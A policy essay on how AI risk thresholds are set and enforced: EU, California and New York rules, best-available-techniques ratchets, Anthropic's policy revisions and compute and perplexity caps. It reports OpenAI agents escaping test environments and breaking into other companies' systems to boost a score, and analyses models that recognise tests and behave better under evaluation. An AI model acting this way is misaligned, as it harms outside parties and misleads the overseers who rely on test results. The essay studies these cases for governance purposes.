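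Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, proposed estimating probability and severity wherever possible, using detailed scenarios where the numbers would be too uncertain, and relying on capabilities alone only where scenarios also fail. They thought cybersecurity was the best place to start. Organisations already report many attacks, and minor attacks with AI will probably come before major ones, so forecasters can check their estimates against events. They were less hopeful about estimating the risk of losing control over an AI system, because the possible outcomes vary so much. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that the field still notably lacked a stable scientific consensus, and warned that some emerging AI safety practices may undermine established risk management.

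### The European code

The European code of practice, published in July 2025, has some of the most detailed threshold rules for AI. Developers can voluntarily follow it to comply with the AI Act. The main provisions are in Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Measure 4.1 requires developers to define measurable capability tiers, at least one not yet reached, for each systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models). In the weapon example, a developer whose model doubles success at one step might set its next tier at doubling success at all four. It would then have to describe the safeguards that the more dangerous model will need and estimate when it will have such a model. This is useful because it makes the developer think about the next model before money depends on its release.

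The developer must also include a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that do not bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The code does not specify how large the margin should be.

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that they soon will be, it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again.

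The developer writes the tiers, decides how they determine what is acceptable, and judges whether its own model passes, so the code does not set a fixed limit. It gives no maximum probability or number of deaths. It also lets developers express risk in words, and one of its example estimates is "moderate". The government in the worked example chose 1 in 1,000, but a company following the code could choose 1 in 50, or describe the risk as moderate and give no number.

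The company does have to justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It must give the office an unredacted copy of its framework and, before putting a model on the market, report why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used and what would make its reasoning fail. Officials can challenge a poor justification, but the code sets no level of risk for them to judge it against. EPA was in a similar position before 1990, when it had to interpret "an ample margin of safety", but it set the limits itself.

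### California and New York

American state laws also leave the thresholds to developers. Their main addition is a legal penalty for companies that break their own rules.

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with it. Within 30 days of materially changing the framework, the developer must publish the new version and a justification. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

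The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Like Anthropic's draft bill, the definition gives no probability, so "material" could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand. It determines what developers must assess and report, but does not stop them from releasing a model that poses such a risk.

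New York came closer to setting a real limit. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This threshold was vague, because a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, but developers did not write it themselves. Amendments in March 2026 removed the prohibition, along with a duty to hire an independent auditor every year, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

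The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies California's law. Companies that fail to follow their own frameworks face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The governor has said that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*. That would go well beyond the present law, which requires companies to disclose their safeguards and follow the safeguards they disclose.

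The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar law in Illinois, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against writing today's safeguards into a statute, but a weaker one against writing down a tolerable level of harm, which need not change when the technology does. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them an awkward incentive to keep those frameworks vague, because the attorney general can check a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 1,000 but has very little to check in a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

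### A hundredfold uncertainty

Even if a legislature set a numerical threshold, someone would still have to estimate each model's risk, and the worked example shows how heavily such estimates depend on assumptions. It assumed ten attempts a year, but nobody knows how many people would try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. With one attempt a year, safeguards would need to stop only a third of attempts to keep the stronger model within the threshold, but with a hundred they would need to stop more than 99%. The same threshold can therefore require weak safeguards or nearly perfect ones, depending on a guess about the number of attempts that testing the model cannot improve.

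Defenders of thresholds can reply that a regulator accepts some level of risk even if its rule doesn't state one. If it requires the best available safeguards, and these stop 80% of attempts, it has accepted whatever harm the other 20% cause. With the example's figures, that is a 0.3% chance per year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The regulator may not know this figure and would probably be reluctant to announce it, but leaving it unstated doesn't reduce the risk.

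Anyone who lets a dangerous technology onto the market has accepted some level of risk, and it seems better to argue about that openly. But a written number would not necessarily lead to better decisions, because when the inputs are this uncertain, a company can choose the assumptions that produce the answer it wants. The experts in the survey strongly agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). A rule that requires a specific safeguard can be harder to cheat, even if it is less principled.

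A sensible compromise might be for a public body, rather than the developer, to supply the assumptions about the outside world. Caputo and colleagues similarly suggest that government AI safety institutes provide information about the wider risk landscape while companies test their models' capabilities. Every developer would then use the same number of attempts per year, so even if the number was wrong, no company could skew it in its own favour.

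### Marginal risk

A threshold for marginal risk, the risk that a model adds, also needs a baseline, because the added risk depends on what else is available. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A developer could instead compare its model with everything available today, including its rivals' models.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model needs safeguards. If a rival has already released an unprotected model that doubles success at all four steps, a new model with the same abilities adds almost no risk and would pass the 1-in-1,000 test without any safeguards. Measured against the tools of 2021, the same model would have to stop 14 of every 15 attempts to pass.

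A reasonable argument for the newer baseline is that if terrorists can already get the same help elsewhere, keeping one more model off the market saves few lives and deprives honest users of its benefits. But this baseline also lets small additions of risk accumulate. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 0.9 in 1,000 to the risk left by the one before, every release is within the limit, yet together they add 9 in 1,000, which is nine times the limit. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts risk from all the companies collectively, while most discussion is about one company's procedures at a time.

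Existing rules handle this inconsistently. The European code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already free to download, which is marginal reasoning with rivals in the baseline. The California and New York laws partly exclude rivals. They let developers disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models), for example a textbook.

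Nuclear regulators deal with accumulation by looking at both each increase in risk and the total. If a change to an American plant would raise its yearly chance of core damage by between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the regulator normally also wants to know that the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. An AI regulator could do the same by setting a ceiling for the whole industry, but an individual developer couldn't because it doesn't know enough about its rivals' models and safeguards. Dropping the word "marginal" from a rule wouldn't solve the problem, because a law that requires only "reasonable" safeguards leaves a judge or an official to pick the baseline, and the obvious choice is what competitors are doing.

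### How sure is sure enough?

Critics also object that thresholds rarely specify how confident anyone must be that a model is below them. Suppose the limit on added risk is 1 in 1,000 and a developer's best estimate is 0.5 in 1,000, but the developer is only 90% sure that the true figure lies between 0.05 and 5 in 1,000. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, in which the estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the average risk is about 1.3 in 1,000. The best estimate is then below the limit even though the average is above it, and there is a 31% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit.

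None of these ways of reading the estimate is a mistake, but a company that wants to release its model will prefer the first. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues wanted thresholds to account for uncertainty (1.38) and wanted outsiders to be able to verify them (1.56, the highest score of the 98 statements). The European code's safety margin accounts for uncertainty in principle, but the developer chooses its size. New York's original audit requirement would have provided some outside verification.

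A regulator who accepts the best estimate in this example accepts a 31% chance that the added risk is above the limit, even if the rule doesn't mention confidence. A threshold could instead require the developer to be 95% sure that the added risk is below 1 in 1,000. With this much uncertainty, the developer's best estimate could be no higher than a tenth of the limit, and safeguards on the stronger model would have to stop 149 of every 150 attempts. If better testing narrowed the uncertainty to a factor of three in each direction, the best estimate could rise to a third of the limit and the safeguards could let through 1 attempt in 45. Developers would then have a much stronger commercial reason to measure their risks well than they do when they can set the margin themselves.

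## What developers do once they reach the limit

Safeguards cost money and slow products down, so a developer that only wants to comply will stop adding them once it reaches the legal limit. The resulting protection depends on where the rule sets the limit and on whether anyone can tell that the developer has reached it.

### The cheapest way to comply

Let r be the chance that an AI model causes a particular disaster in a given year, and C(r) the yearly cost of the safeguards that hold the risk at r. Lower risk costs more. Under a fixed risk threshold of L, a company that wants to spend as little as possible solves this problem:

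minimise C(r), subject to r ≤ L

Under a fixed threshold L, a company stops reducing its risk r at r = L, because any further reduction costs money and earns nothing. Under a best available techniques (BAT) rule, the limit is B, the risk that the best performer achieves, and the company stops at r = B for the same reason. Neither rule affects a company that would have gone lower anyway.

Suppose a model without safeguards has a 4% chance of causing the disaster, and each halving of the risk costs $10million a year. A threshold of 1% requires two halvings, or $20 million a year. If the best developer in the industry has reduced its risk to 0.4%, a BAT rule requires the others to spend about $33 million a year to match it. At 0.4%, a developer's risk could rise by 0.6 percentage points without exceeding the threshold, but any rise would violate the BAT rule.

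The difference adds up across an industry. If ten models each carry a 1% risk and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. At 0.4% each, it is 3.9%. Real failures probably aren't independent, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Disasters would then happen in fewer years, but several at a time. The BAT rule's advantage shrinks as the industry grows, as it did on the river with thirty factories. With 25 models at 0.4% each, the combined risk is 9.5%, almost the same as for ten models at 1%.

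All of this assumes the threshold is laxer than best practice. To meet a threshold of 0.2%, a developer would have to halve the risk once more than any developer has managed. The BAT rule would then leave more risk than the threshold.

Now suppose somebody invents a safeguard that halves the risk for $5 million instead of $10 million. Under the 1% threshold, the company's costs fall from $20 million to $10 million and the risk stays at 1%. Under the BAT rule, its costs fall to about $17 million and the risk stays at 0.4%, at least until the regulator recalculates. The prospect of that recalculation gives the inventor a reason to keep quiet about the safeguard. Under a charge of $50 million a year for each percentage point of risk, the company keeps adding safeguards until the next reduction costs more than it saves in charges, which happens at about 0.29% with the old safeguard and 0.14%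 with the new one.

Liability could have a similar effect. If the disaster would do $5 billion of damage and the developer had to pay for all of it, each percentage point of risk would cost it $50 million a year on average. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so this incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. Permits are another way to put a price on risk. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for the computing power used in large training runs. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run.

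A charge on risk requires better measurement than a limit does. To enforce a 1% threshold, a regulator only has to know whether a model's risk is above or below 1%, but to set a charge, it needs a figure for every model. Risk estimates for biological attacks can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and a charge based on them could be wrong by as much.

### Car makers and paper mills

The US federal gas guzzler tax provides a good test of whether firms stop once they reach a limit. Cars rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more are exempt, those just below that are taxed $1,000, and the tax rises in steps to $7,700 for cars rated below 12.5. If manufacturers ignored the steps, about as many models would have ratings just below a cut-off as just above one. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found an excess of models just above. Manufacturers apparently raised ratings by a tenth or two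 of a mile per gallon where doing so reduced the tax.

This supports the model's assumption about companies but doesn't favour either design. A car maker that adjusts its engine to barely clear a government cut-off would presumably do the same for a floor calculated from its best competitor's performance.

Water pollution looks different at first, because many American factories discharge well below their legal limits, which a company that only minimised the cost of safeguards would never do. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, compared discharges from pulp and paper mills before and after regulators issued a fine. When a regulator fined one mill, other mills nearby cut their discharges too, including mills already well within their limits. In a 2005 paper on the same industry, Shimshack and Ward had estimated that one additional fine reduced a state's violation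 rate by about two-thirds in the following year.

In their explanation, mills still minimise costs but can't fully control their discharges, which vary from month to month with the weather, the machinery and the wood. A mill that aimed exactly at its limit would break the law about half the time, so mills aim lower, and lower still when they expect regulators to punish violations. Some over-compliance is also a by-product, since equipment that a mill installs to meet a strict limit on one pollutant may remove others.

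So how far a firm stays below the limit depends on how uncertain its results are and how much a violation would cost it. Uncertainty makes a paper mill cautious because the mill must regularly measure and report its discharges, and a regulator can fine it when they are too high. AI developers face more uncertainty than any paper mill, but no American state fines them for exceeding a level of risk. New York will fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the fine is up to $1 million for a first violation, which is small compared with the $13 million a year difference between the two levels of protection in the example above. Without a measured limit and a large penalty, uncertainty gives a company more room to argue that it has complied.

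### Cheating the test

A company can also lower the measured risk without lowering the actual risk. From 2009, for example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

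Inspectors repeating the official test would not have found this. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They found one Volkswagen emitting 15 to 35 times the limit. The EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, in addition to a much larger settlement with owners and regulators.

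Any limit that relies on a known test gives companies a reason to design for the test. EPA had considered what technology could achieve when it set the limit that Volkswagen evaded, so the case doesn't favor BAT rules over fixed thresholds.

Volkswagen broke the law and was punished, but others have got around a rule while obeying its wording. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article about rules that rely on imperfect stand-ins for what lawmakers want, describes a Soviet missile system from the 1960s. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they didn't count as being in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording in 1979. AI rules may be more exposed to the Soviet kind of evasion, since so many of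 them use stand-ins such as training compute.

### Clean air that has to stay clean

Fixed thresholds create a problem where conditions are already better than the limit. In 1970, much of the rural American West had far cleaner air than the new national standards required. If those standards had been the only rule, companies could have built power stations there until the air was as dirty as the law allowed.

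The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued to prevent this. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), a federal court in Washington ordered EPA not to approve state plans that let clean air get significantly worse, even if it would stay within the standards. The judge relied on the Clean Air Act's stated purpose to "protect and enhance" air quality. The Supreme Court divided four to four in 1973, which left the order in force. EPA wrote rules to carry it out, and in 1977 Congress added a fuller version of them to the Act.

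The resulting programme, called prevention of significant deterioration, adds a second limit based on existing pollution levels. The 1977 law let yearly average sulphur dioxide rise by no more than 2 micrograms per cubic metre above the baseline in the largest national parks and wilderness areas, and by no more than 20 in most other clean places. An ordinary rural county with a baseline of 10 micrograms could therefore go up only to 30, although the national standard was 80. Anyone building a large new source also had to install the best available control technology, the requirement that led to the dispute over the Alaskan zinc mine.

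Congress thus kept the fixed threshold as a ceiling and used a BAT rule to stop companies from raising pollution to that level, though they can still use up the 20 micrograms.

An AI regulator could copy this. If a developer's current model carries a risk of 0.2% and the legal limit is 1%, the rule might cap its next model at 0.3%. Choosing what has to stay the same is difficult, because a new model is usually more capable than the last one and so can be more dangerous behind identical safeguards. A rule against weakening safeguards would be easier to check, but it would let the risk rise with every release. Under a rule against raising the risk, developers would have to improve safeguards as fast as their models improve, and regulators would need risk estimates that nobody can yet make well.

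### When the company writes the limit

A frontier developer, unlike a paper mill with a permit, can rewrite the rules that limit it. When a model approaches a threshold in the developer's framework, the company can add safeguards, wait, or change the threshold. Anthropic's framework is the easiest to study because the company publishes a log of its revisions. The log, included in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives reasons for most of the changes.

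In October 2024, Anthropic changed its planned response to a model becoming able to copy itself and survive on its own. The 2023 policy would have automatically required stricter safeguards, but the new one called for more testing and faster preparation instead, because the company no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had originally chosen, required the stricter safeguards. Anthropic also lengthened one interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of thoroughly. It dropped a sixfold safety buffer from its testing method on the grounds that the science could not support a precise figure. The same revision also tightened the policy by adding a new threshold for models that speed up AI research.

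The May 2025 change came at a more suspicious time. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards cover models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The security rules had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated employees controlled by a foreign state. The revision dropped that requirement for all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. That may well be right, but Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect the same month, so it relaxed the requirement just as it had to start meeting it, as the cost-minimising model predicts.

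Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it had to. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version removed this language. The new version also turned some future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights. The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones.

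Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, since RAND, a research organisation, judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

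Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The gas guzzler tax has the same flaw, since a company near a cutoff gains a great deal from a small change in its score. In Anthropic's case, the company also did the scoring.

Anthropic has reworded several thresholds since then, and the one for automated AI research has changed the most. In 2025, a model crossed the lower of two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both with a single threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Since July 2026, the threshold has been crossed if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists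 and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The company could now automate all its junior researchers' work without crossing the threshold, whereas in 2025 that level of automation would have crossed one and obliged the company to make a detailed case for safety.

The revised threshold for new kinds of biological weapon is harder to classify. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a skilled team to make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since May, the model has had to substitute for scarce world-class experts, which is a higher bar, but the weapon only has to be about as bad as COVID-19.

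Outsiders can't easily judge how close Anthropic is to these lines. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said much of this evidence could be read in more than one way.

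None of this proves that Anthropic moved its thresholds to save money. The company gave reasons at the time, some of them good. Williams and Freund point out that it did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and they came to think that honest limits are better than promises a company won't keep. Anthropic also says the old policy partly worked as intended, because the company built better filters for dangerous requests to meet ASL-3. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, much as a paper mill aims below its limit when it is uncertain.

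Still, the pattern fits a company that improves until it meets its limit and then reconsiders the next one. Version 3.4 recommends that the whole industry apply stronger protections to models that can help design new biological weapons than to models that can only help with known ones. For its own models, Anthropic firmly promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in both cases, though it would apply them to more kinds of use. A government could prevent this kind of drift by setting the threshold itself, as the EPA sets pollution limits, and requiring companies to request any change publicly.

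### Staying under a compute cut-off

Compute cut-offs resemble the gas guzzler tax in that crossing a set number triggers new duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Cohere, a company that builds AI models, warned in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that such cut-offs could lead developers to game the number instead of dealing with the risk. Christoph likewise says his permits would have to solve the problem of developers splitting up a training run to stay below a cut-off.

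Both are predictions, and there seems to be no published evidence that a developer has deliberately kept a training run just below a legal cut-off. Such evidence would be hard to find. Sallee and Slemrod could compare the published ratings of a great many car models, but there are far fewer large AI models, and many developers don't disclose how much compute they used. The incentive to stay below a cut-off may also be weak for leading developers, because the extra ability from a larger training run is probably worth far more to them than the cost of a framework and some reports. A smaller company whose next model would land slightly above the cut-off has more to gain from making the model smaller.

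Developers also have less need to trim a training run if they can improve the model in other ways. Cohere listed several such methods, including cleaner data, training on the outputs of stronger models and letting a model use tools. Its examples included a model with 8 billion weights that outperformed one with 180 billion. A compute limit that seriously constrained developers would push them towards these methods.

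### A cap on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limits based on a model's ability instead of the computing behind it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for leading developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

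The suggested measure is perplexity. A language model begins training by learning to predict the next piece of text, and its "loss" is a penalty that gets larger the less probability it gave to the text that followed. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, where lower is also better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI comes mostly from improvement at predicting text. Pachocki published the company's own scores even though they help competitors see where it stands.

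A perplexity cap has the advantage of accounting for more efficient training methods, which lower perplexity without extra compute and so escape a compute cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. But perplexity covers only the first stage of training. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks, which can add a lot of ability without changing the perplexity score.

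Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A Japanese summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them: loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, a developer can shift the number by changing its training mix or the test format, and a cap would steer development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

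In figures that oaoage reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable of the two.

Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the strongest examples come from OpenAI's own models. Those models are also older, and perplexity may track capability better over long periods than between individual releases. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap would slow progress, using models whose weights anyone can download. At a given perplexity, these models still gained capability 52% as fast as the best of them did overall, with a 95% confidence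 interval of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure it would, especially once a cap left reinforcement learning and longer thinking time as the main ways to improve.

Half speed would still be a large effect, and it could give safety researchers time they badly need. But a perplexity cap would not fix the level of danger, because models would keep getting more capable under it. Companies' figures also aren't currently comparable, since each company measures loss with its own code, so enforcing a common limit would first require running the same test on every company's models. Kaplan has offered to collaborate, and oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

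### Pauses at OpenAI

Developers don't always go as far as the rules allow. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Constantin describes another pause, in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

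A company that cared only about the cost of legal compliance would have kept training unless it expected that to break a rule. The most obvious explanation for stopping is that the company has other concerns. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems is a bad product, and a serious accident could lead to lawsuits, new laws and the loss of large customers. Some of the people in charge are presumably also worried about the risk for its own sake. These concerns lower the level of risk that a developer would choose without any rule.

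These private reasons work best when the danger is also a commercial problem. Business customers notice when an agent exceeds its instructions, but they have much less reason to notice that a model would help one user in ten million build a weapon. Competition also limits how long a company will hold back alone, and OpenAI now argues for shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. It remains to be seen what a developer would do if it couldn't fix the problem and a competitor was about to release something better.

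### Models that recognise tests

Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe enough, but a test can mislead even an honest developer if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't guarantee its safety case against sabotage by AI, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make cars behave differently during emissions tests, but an AI model can develop such behavior without anyone intending it. Developers adjust a model in training according to how it behaves in situations that resemble tests, so the training may teach it to behave well in those situations in particular.

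Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of the situations that could prompt it, but recognises three out of four tests as tests and never does it in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, so the model will pass a 1% limit even though its true rate is twice that.

A fixed threshold would have passed one bad model, but a BAT rule could spread a bad method through the industry. If a rival's model has a true rate of 0.8% and never recognises a test, testers will measure 0.8% and rank it as the worse of the two. The regulator will then set the performance floor at 0.5% and tell the safer developer to copy the more dangerous one's methods. The safer developer might reach 0.5% by making its own model better at spotting tests.

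The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring cars' emissions in ordinary use. The nearest equivalent for AI is comparing models' behavior in real work with their test results. That should reveal everyday deception or cheating, which happens often enough to measure. It helps much less with sabotage that a model might attempt once in a million tasks, because the harm would already have happened by the time anyone had counted a few cases.

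## How the limit tightens, and how it slips

In the example industry, the best developer had cut its risk to 0.4%, so a BAT rule held every developer to that level. If a new safeguard lets that developer reach 0.2%, the others can stay at 0.4% until somebody changes the rule. A BAT rule therefore needs a ratchet, a mechanism that tightens the limit over time and makes it hard to loosen. Without one, the rule becomes a fixed limit based on what the industry could do in the year the regulator wrote it.

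### Reviews on a calendar

The simplest way to tighten a limit over time is to set a date by which the regulator must review it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review as the default for emerging technologies, because regulators know little at the start and the technology keeps changing.

EPA must review its toxic air limits at least every eight years and revise them "as necessary" to account for developments in pollution control. It doesn't have to run the section 112 formula again, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Association of Battery Recyclers v. EPA* (2013). If the best five plants in the mercury example cut their average emissions from 4 grams to 2, the limit stays at 4 grams unless EPA judges that it should change. The formula made the first round of limits comparatively quick to issue, but later rounds again depend on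 judgements that companies can dispute.

The European Commission aims to revise each industry's reference document within eight years of the last version. After it adopts new conclusions, national authorities have four years to update permits and make sure that plants comply. A technique proven just after one set of conclusions could therefore take twelve years to reach every plant even if everyone keeps to the timetable, and they often don't. The first European document for slaughterhouses dates from 2005, and the Commission didn't adopt the conclusions that replaced it until 2023. For AI, even the official timetable would be far too slow. An eight-year cycle that began when OpenAI released GPT-4, in March 2023, would bring the first review in 2031.

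American water law sets a shorter cycle, requiring EPA to review its industrial discharge limits at least every five years and revise them if appropriate. But in 2022 the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, found that for more than 30 years EPA had not updated the limits for about two-thirds of the 59 industries that have them. The limits for oil refineries date from 1985, and EPA did not revise those for power stations between 1982 and 2015. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 2015 update because EPA had again accepted settling ponds, which the judges considered outdated, as the best technology for some kinds of wastewater.

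Nobody is penalized when a review is late. The delay saves companies money, and environmental groups have to sue to get a new deadline. In the 1990 air law, Congress threatened to make the states set limits plant by plant if EPA fell too far behind on the first round of limits, but it made no such threat for late reviews.

Even when a review tightens a limit, the government can later reverse it, and it can cite the availability of technology to justify either decision. In 2024 EPA used the eight-year review to lower the limits on toxic metals from coal-fired power stations. In April 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of those stations for two years, on the grounds that the necessary technology wasn't commercially available, and two months later EPA proposed to repeal the change.

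AI companies' own schedules slip too, on a smaller scale. Anthropic finished a round of model tests three days late. The delay did no harm, but the company responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

### Japan's best refrigerator

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, ties the limit to the best product on sale. For each type of appliance or vehicle, a government committee finds the most energy-efficient model on the market, adds an allowance for the progress it expects, and makes the result the target for the whole industry several years later. In the target year, the average efficiency of the products a manufacturer ships in that category must reach the target. The government can publicly name a company that falls short and order it to improve. When the target year arrives, the committee can set a new target based on the best model then on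 sale.

Early results for two products exceeded the programme's forecasts. The efficiency of home air conditioners rose by 67.8% between 1997 and 2004, against a forecast of 66.1%, so a typical new machine gave the same cooling for about 40% less electricity. Refrigerators used 55.2% less electricity in 2004 than in 1998, against a forecast of 30.5%. Some of this would have happened anyway, since both products were improving before the programme began. The refrigerator figure is also less impressive than it looks, because refrigerators used far more electricity in people's kitchens than in the official laboratory test, which Japan replaced in 2006 for that reason.

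Top Runner avoids the weakness of the American reviews because nobody has to show that a tighter limit is "necessary", only that a better refrigerator exists. The committee still has some discretion, since it chooses the categories and can leave out models that use an unusual technology, but it starts from a product that anyone can buy and test.

AI has no equivalent of the electricity meter, so a regulator would first need a common test of safeguards. It would also have to drop the averaging, which suits electricity because every kilowatt-hour saved counts the same. If a developer has three models whose safeguards stop 99% of dangerous attempts and a fourth whose safeguards stop 60%, the average is about 89%, but anyone planning an attack will use the fourth.

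### Wording that moves with the field

Lawmakers can also write a standard that is supposed to tighten by itself. The "state of the art" in the European code of practice changes as the field advances, so no committee has to set a new number.

The code adds a timetable. Under Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's text, a developer must keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art". It must reassess the framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework, or its adherence to it, is no longer adequate. A serious incident involving a similar model at another company can count as reasonable grounds. In the assessment, the developer must consider how it expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months and list any failures to follow the framework. It logs each change with the reasons and gives the AI Office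 the new version within five business days.

This is much faster than eight years, so a good method could spread quickly. If one company publishes a clearly better way of testing for weapons knowledge, every other signatory should have to consider it within a year, except a developer that can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means. The code also recognises that a developer may reach an equal or better result by a cheaper method, which keeps some of the freedom that environmental law gives factories.

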